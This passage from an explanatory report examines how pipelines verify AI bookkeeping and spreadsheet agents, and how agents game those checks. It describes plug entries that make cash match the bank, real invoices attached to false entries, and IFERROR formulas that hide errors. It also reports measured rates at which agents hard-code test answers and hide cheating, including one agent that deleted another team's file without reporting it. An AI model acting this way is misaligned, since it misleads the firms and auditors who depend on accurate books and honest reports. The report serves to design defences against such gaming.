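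The formula also shows that a verifier can lower accuracy. If it raised false alarms on 10% of the correct workbooks and a fifth of the resulting repairs introduced errors, accuracy would fall from 90% to 89.7%. Tripling recall to 60% without adding false alarms would instead raise accuracy by 4.5 points.

In another run, Claude Opus 4.6 did the comparison itself in place of the small model, and the number of repaired workbooks fell from six to two. In a second test, where the system had to reject questions based on invented facts, the same kind of change lowered the share of correct rejections by 4 to 5 percentage points. Dastidar concludes that a verifier should be independent of the model that did the work.

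The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The spreadsheet result rests on a difference of four workbooks in a single run, and the company that sells the agent did the study. The small model was also trained for its job, partly on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, so it was more specialised than the larger model but not fully independent of it. The study did not include a third run with a strong model from another company, which could have helped to separate the effects of independence and training.

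### Coverage, quality and independence

Much of the variation between these results comes from how many errors the rules cover, how good the judge is, and whether the judge and its evidence are independent of the agent.

A deterministic check tends to catch either all errors of a given type or none. In *trajectory-judge* (2026), a program with eight rules caught every error of four types in agents' logs and none of two others. One of the types it missed was the use of a wrong tool. A rule added later caught all 50 of those errors and raised no false alarms on the clean logs. But it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the first eight rules had accepted, so it probably described the expected sequence of steps too narrowly. A judge adds most for types of error that the existing rules miss and for which nobody has found a sound rule.

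A rule can also make a good model's results worse. In one case in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a rule rejected values that the model had read correctly, and accuracy fell from 60% to 45%. FinVerBench's thirty rules similarly rejected every correct set of accounts.

The judge's quality matters most when it has a lot of freedom. Permission to override helped Claude Sonnet 4.6 and hurt Qwen3.6-27B on the same cases. When the judge only supplies facts, a weaker model may be enough. With a prover making the decision, a 7-billion-parameter judge detected more than 90% of the invented results from agents ten times its size. The accuracy of ordinary judges fell from 78–85% on the smallest agents to 62–71% on the largest.

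A better model doesn't fix every verifier mistake, though. Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Terra on some tasks where their verifier had made mistakes. In one task, the agent had to find the fifth most similar document in a collection. Luna had accepted a wrong answer because it matched the agent's own ranking, while Terra declined to confirm it. But both models rejected a correct video program because it used a basic Python module that wasn't on the task's list of permitted libraries.

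A second judge adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. When AUDITFLOW ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, its two auditors, which shared that model and the same checks, reached the same verdict in 992 of 1,000 cases. They agreed in 119 of the 123 cases the system got wrong, so the second auditor could expose very few of the first one's mistakes.

The evidence also has to be independent of the agent. In another of Sun and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to recover a damaged database. Luna and Terra both accepted a failed attempt because they compared the result with the database the agent itself had repaired.

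## What happens when the agent can see the checks?

When a check fails, many pipelines return the work to the agent with a description of the failure. Suppose the agent forgot September's hosting bill, and the pipeline reports that the books show 300 more cash than the bank does. The agent can find the missing bill and post it, or it can post any other entry that lowers cash by 300. The bank check passes either way. Telling the two apart requires a correct answer that the agent can't see.

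### Feedback from the agent's own entries

FinBalance supplies such an answer. Tumpati and colleagues wrote a program that generates documents for fictional businesses, such as invoices, contracts and bank statements, along with the correct entries and balance sheet, which the model can't see. The main test has 710 bundles of documents from eight industries. In 480 of them the documents agree, and the model has to write the entries, cite a source for each and report a balance sheet. In the other 230 the documents contradict each other. In one, a business charges a customer no sales tax because of an exemption certificate that has expired. The right answer there is to name the type of contradiction and return no entries and no balance sheet.

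The researchers scored each model's balance sheet, and then scored a second one that code had produced by replaying the model's entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Replayed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok 4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
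| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

The last four models have gaps of 26 to 41 percentage points. They often wrote entries with the right accounts and amounts but added them up wrongly. Grok 4.3 has a small gap because it left out more than half of the entries and its balance sheet was incomplete in the same way. Accuracy also depended heavily on difficulty, with Gemini 3 Flash reporting a correct balance sheet for 95% of the simplest bundles and 2% of the hardest.

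The feedback test used a smaller set of 143 bundles and three of the models with a gap (Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B and Claude Haiku 4.5). Code replayed the model's entries, compared the result with the model's own balance sheet and returned the difference for each section. A typical message gave current assets as $48,500 on the balance sheet and $51,300 in the replay, a difference of −$2,800. The model could then revise its answer once, without being given the correct figures or any hint about which entries were wrong.

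The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. The researchers compared the revised balance sheets with the hidden answer, so the gain reflects real corrections. Changing good entries to fit a bad balance sheet could have satisfied the feedback, but it would not have raised the score. In 45 cases, Gemini's entries were right but its balance sheet was wrong. Revising once corrected the balance sheet in 38 of them, while letting code choose the best of three separate attempts corrected it in only 13.

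The rate at which the models identified contradictions also fell, by 13 points for Gemini, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Across the 23 bundles, these are net losses of three, four and twelve, and Gemini's loss could be due to chance. After a second round of feedback, Gemini's gain on balance sheets grew to 36 points and its loss on contradictions to 22, which is statistically significant.

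Tumpati and colleagues attribute the loss to the feedback listing differences to remove without giving a model that hasn't noticed the conflict between the documents any reason to question them. This is plausible, but it can't fully explain the loss. A model that raised no flag in its first answer had already missed the contradiction, so a bad revision could not lower its score further. For the rate to fall, models must have failed to flag contradictions that they flagged when they worked without feedback. Perhaps they withdrew a flag after seeing the differences, or perhaps their first answers differed between the two tests. The researchers did not establish the mechanism.

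For this kind of error, a firm can get most of the benefit without feedback. If code had replaced Gemini's balance sheet with the replayed one, the share of correct balance sheets in the main test would have risen by 31 points, about as much as feedback raised it in the smaller test. The model would not have had to revise anything, so it would have been under no pressure to reconcile conflicting documents. Feedback is worth the risk mainly for errors that code can detect but not repair, such as a missing bill.

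### A year of real books

An older test suggests what happens when agents work to pass checks for months. In July 2025 Penrose, a research company in New York, published AccountingBench, in which models closed a year of books for a real software company. According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025), the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later the overall balances were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

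The models kept passing the reconciliation checks while this happened. Readers discussing the benchmark on frontpage, a news and comment site, quote Penrose as explaining that a model can get past the check by "inventing false transactions or pulling in unrelated ones". Penrose had explicitly told the models not to do this. Ordinary mistakes also contributed to the 15%, so the figure is not a measure of cheating. Models put transactions in the wrong category or recorded them before understanding the data, and then struggled to correct the books.

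Those models are now well over a year old. In the accounting test that Benchek and colleagues published in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 came first, meeting 56.4% of the experts' criteria. No model got more than 2.6% of the tasks completely right in all eight attempts, and 93 of the 160 tasks were never solved by any model. The researchers had picked tasks on which three strong models did badly, so models should do better on everyday bookkeeping. They attributed most of the failures in 74 poor runs by the top three models to faulty reasoning about documents the model had found, and none to misusing a tool. The test didn't measure how often models force figures to agree.

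### The plug entry

The September books leave out the hosting bill, so they show 12,200 in cash while the bank shows 11,900. After the bank check fails, the agent removes the difference with a plug entry, debiting equipment 300 and crediting cash 300.

Cash is now 11,900 and equipment is 1,800, so assets are 13,700. Equity is also 13,700, made up of the opening 10,000 and a profit of 3,700. The correct profit is 3,400. Profit was already 300 too high before the plug, because the agent had left out the bill. The plug then removed the difference of 300 that would have led someone to the bill.

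If the pipeline then reports that the new entry has no supporting document, the agent may attach the hosting invoice to it. The invoice is real, and its amount, date and supplier match the payment.

| Check | Bill left out | Plug without a document | Plug with the hosting invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry sums to zero | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Trial balance | Pass: 14,000 on each side | Pass: 14,000 on each side | Pass: 14,000 on each side |
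| Assets = equity | Pass: both 13,700 | Pass: both 13,700 | Pass: both 13,700 |
| Cash = bank statement (11,900) | Fail: 12,200 | Pass | Pass |
| Every entry has a matching document | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Every document has an entry | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Equipment = separate equipment list (1,500) | Pass | Fail: 1,800 | Fail: 1,800 |
| Judge: does each invoice fit its account? | Pass | Cannot tell | Fail |

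A provenance check catches the first version of the plug if it compares suppliers as well as amounts. If it compares only amounts, it might match the hosting invoice to the equipment entry on its own. The second version passes the provenance check in both directions. Catching it requires either an equipment list that the agent can't edit or a judge who reads the invoice and decides whether it describes equipment. The original error was an omission that two simple checks would have caught. Two rounds of feedback have turned it into a misclassification.

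Code could also reject this entry under the firm's policy that equipment must cost more than 1,000. An agent that saw the rejection could move the 300 to prepaid expenses, an asset account for services paid for in advance. The judge would then have to find out which months the hosting covers.

One of the commenters on frontpage points out that human bookkeepers make plug entries too. But a person can remember which entry to look into later, while an agent that starts the next month in a new conversation can't unless it left a note.

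### Formulas that hide an error

A spreadsheet agent can do something similar with a single function. In Excel, IFERROR returns the result of a formula if there is one and a substitute of the author's choice if the formula fails. In the earlier example, the text "200 euros" in B3 makes the total =B2+B3+B4 display #VALUE!, so the scan for error values rejects the workbook. A real repair would replace the text with the number 200. The agent could instead write:

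*=B2+IFERROR(VALUE(B3),0)+B4*

The function VALUE can't convert "200 euros" to a number, so IFERROR replaces the error with zero. The total is 400 instead of 600, the profit is 3,600 instead of 3,400, and the scan reports no errors. Wrapping the whole formula in IFERROR would be easier to notice, because it would make September's expenses zero.

A firm can't simply ban IFERROR, because sometimes the substitute is right. If a sheet looks up each client's refunds and a client has none, zero should replace #N/A. Code can list every formula that contains IFERROR, remove the function in a copy of the workbook and recalculate. If a cell now displays an error, IFERROR was hiding it. A judge or a person then has to decide only whether the substitute is right in those cells.

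Comparing the total with the ledger's 600 would also catch this formula. Changing the inputs might not, because entering 300 in B3 would overwrite the faulty text and the formula would then correctly return 700.

### How often do agents cheat?

*Reward hacking* is when an agent satisfies a task's scoring without doing what the task was for. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates from the same test reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

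| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are far too large to be chance, but differences between neighbouring models could be. The uncertainty range for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, is 1.2% to 7.8%. The test also counts behaviour other than working around a check. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. A firm can use the table to rule out some models, but not to predict how many plug entries it will get.

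Asking the agent whether it cheated doesn't help much. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it.

A single model's rate can also change greatly with the situation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and an agent could pass it only by breaking the rules, for example by writing code that detects the test and outputs the expected answer. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test.

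Among GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the team that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. Once a shared record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too.

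This experiment applies to bookkeeping because a faulty test is a check that raises a false alarm. If the 100 for travel is still in transit and a pipeline requires cash to equal the bank balance exactly, the only way to pass is to make correct books wrong. A person who reads the result loses a few minutes to the false alarm, but an agent that keeps working until it passes may make a false entry. Developers should therefore remove false alarms before they let an agent see the results, even if that means catching fewer errors.

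A firm can measure the problem in its own pipeline. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes a way to put detectable shortcuts into test tasks so that code can count how many agents take them. In a ledger task, the developer could remove one bill from the folder but leave its payment on the bank statement, so that the agent has no document from which to post the payment. If the agent makes cash agree with the statement without reporting a problem, the entry it used is probably a plug, and code can find it by its amount.

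### Remedies and what they cost

The firm can show the agent some checks and hold others back until the end. Suppose 100 ledgers fail the bank check and go back to the agent, which repairs 80, plugs 15 and leaves 5 unresolved. The bank check now accepts 95 ledgers, of which 15 (16%) are wrong. If the held-back checks catch 12 of the 15 plugs, the pipeline accepts 83 ledgers, of which 3 (about 4%) are wrong.

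This works only if a failed held-back check goes to a person. If the pipeline returns the result to the agent, the agent can work to pass that check too, as it did when it attached the hosting invoice. Sending failures to people means they have to handle some errors the agent could have fixed. The firm also can't hide a record that the agent needs. Hiding the bank statement would cause more mistakes than it caught, but the agent can post most of September's entries without seeing the equipment list.

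A milder version returns only "bank check failed", without the difference of 300. This helps little, because an agent with access to the bank statement can calculate the difference itself. An honest agent also loses the figure that would have helped it find the bill.

**Outside records.** Checking against the equipment list catches both versions of the plug because the agent does not help write the list. But such records take work to maintain, and a strict provenance check could reject many good entries. Tumpati and colleagues tried two ways to reduce the wrong citations mentioned earlier. Telling the model more firmly to cite correctly lowered their share by only 1.4 points, while removing the irrelevant documents lowered it by 26 points. So it seems better to have code narrow down the documents first, for example by amount and supplier, than to add another instruction.

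The firm can also restrict what the agent posts. It might allow equipment entries only for approved purchases, require a document for every entry that reduces cash, and block changes to closed months. The agent should never be able to edit the bank file, the equipment list or the checking code. In Beancount, the firm could sensibly forbid the "pad" command, which creates plug entries automatically.

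Some evidence suggests that limits of this type help, or at least do little harm. Public Accountant describes a test in which Digits, an accounting software company, compared general-purpose models with its own product on 17,792 real transactions. No general-purpose model put more than 70% of them in the right account, and preventing models from suggesting accounts that the client didn't have reduced errors. Benchek and colleagues tried eight models in a stricter program that gave each agent only the tools it needed and blocked repeated calls. The models' scores rose by 1.2 points on average. The program also let agents delegate work, which may have hidden a small negative effect of the limits.

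Limits do hinder correct but unusual work. In an earlier example, the agent had good reason to open a new liability account when a client paid 500 in advance, but under a strict limit it would have had to wait for approval.

**Reporting the difference.** An agent that can't find the missing 300 needs a way to finish without a false entry, such as posting the amount to a suspense account with a note. The entry debits suspense and credits cash, so cash agrees with the bank just as it does after a plug, but anyone who looks at the suspense account can see that 300 is unexplained. The pipeline has to send this item to a person. If the agent's only instruction is that the suspense account must be empty, it has an incentive to move the 300 to equipment.

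FinBalance's feedback could have offered the model a similar choice. After the list of differences, it could have included instructions to correct the balance sheet if the entries were wrong, or to report a contradiction if the documents were wrong. Whether this would have prevented the loss is unknown, but it would be easy to test.

Every agent in Vaid's experiments could report the faulty test, but many cheated anyway. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the test in all 84 cases where it had seen a teammate's accepted cheat. Agents cheated more after learning that passing work is accepted, so pipeline designers should probably tell them that a documented, unresolved difference is accepted too. Adding a note that the test was faulty reduced copying from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

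Reviewers spend time on each report, and an agent may learn to report every difficult case. The firm can watch for this by recording what share of the reported differences a person resolves from documents the agent already had. If the share is high, the agent is giving up too early.

**Removing old plugs.** A ledger is a record of accepted work, so an agent that reads August's entries to learn how the firm records things may find a plug there and copy the method. In Vaid's experiments, marking cheats as rejected didn't reliably stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated as well. Keeping rejected attempts in a log that auditors can read but agents can't is safer.

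The same experiments suggest starting a new conversation for each job. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first problem came with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rate was 39%. All the experiments used programming problems, so the rates in bookkeeping may be quite different. Starting a new conversation takes little effort, but the agent loses whatever it had correctly learned about the firm unless someone writes that down.
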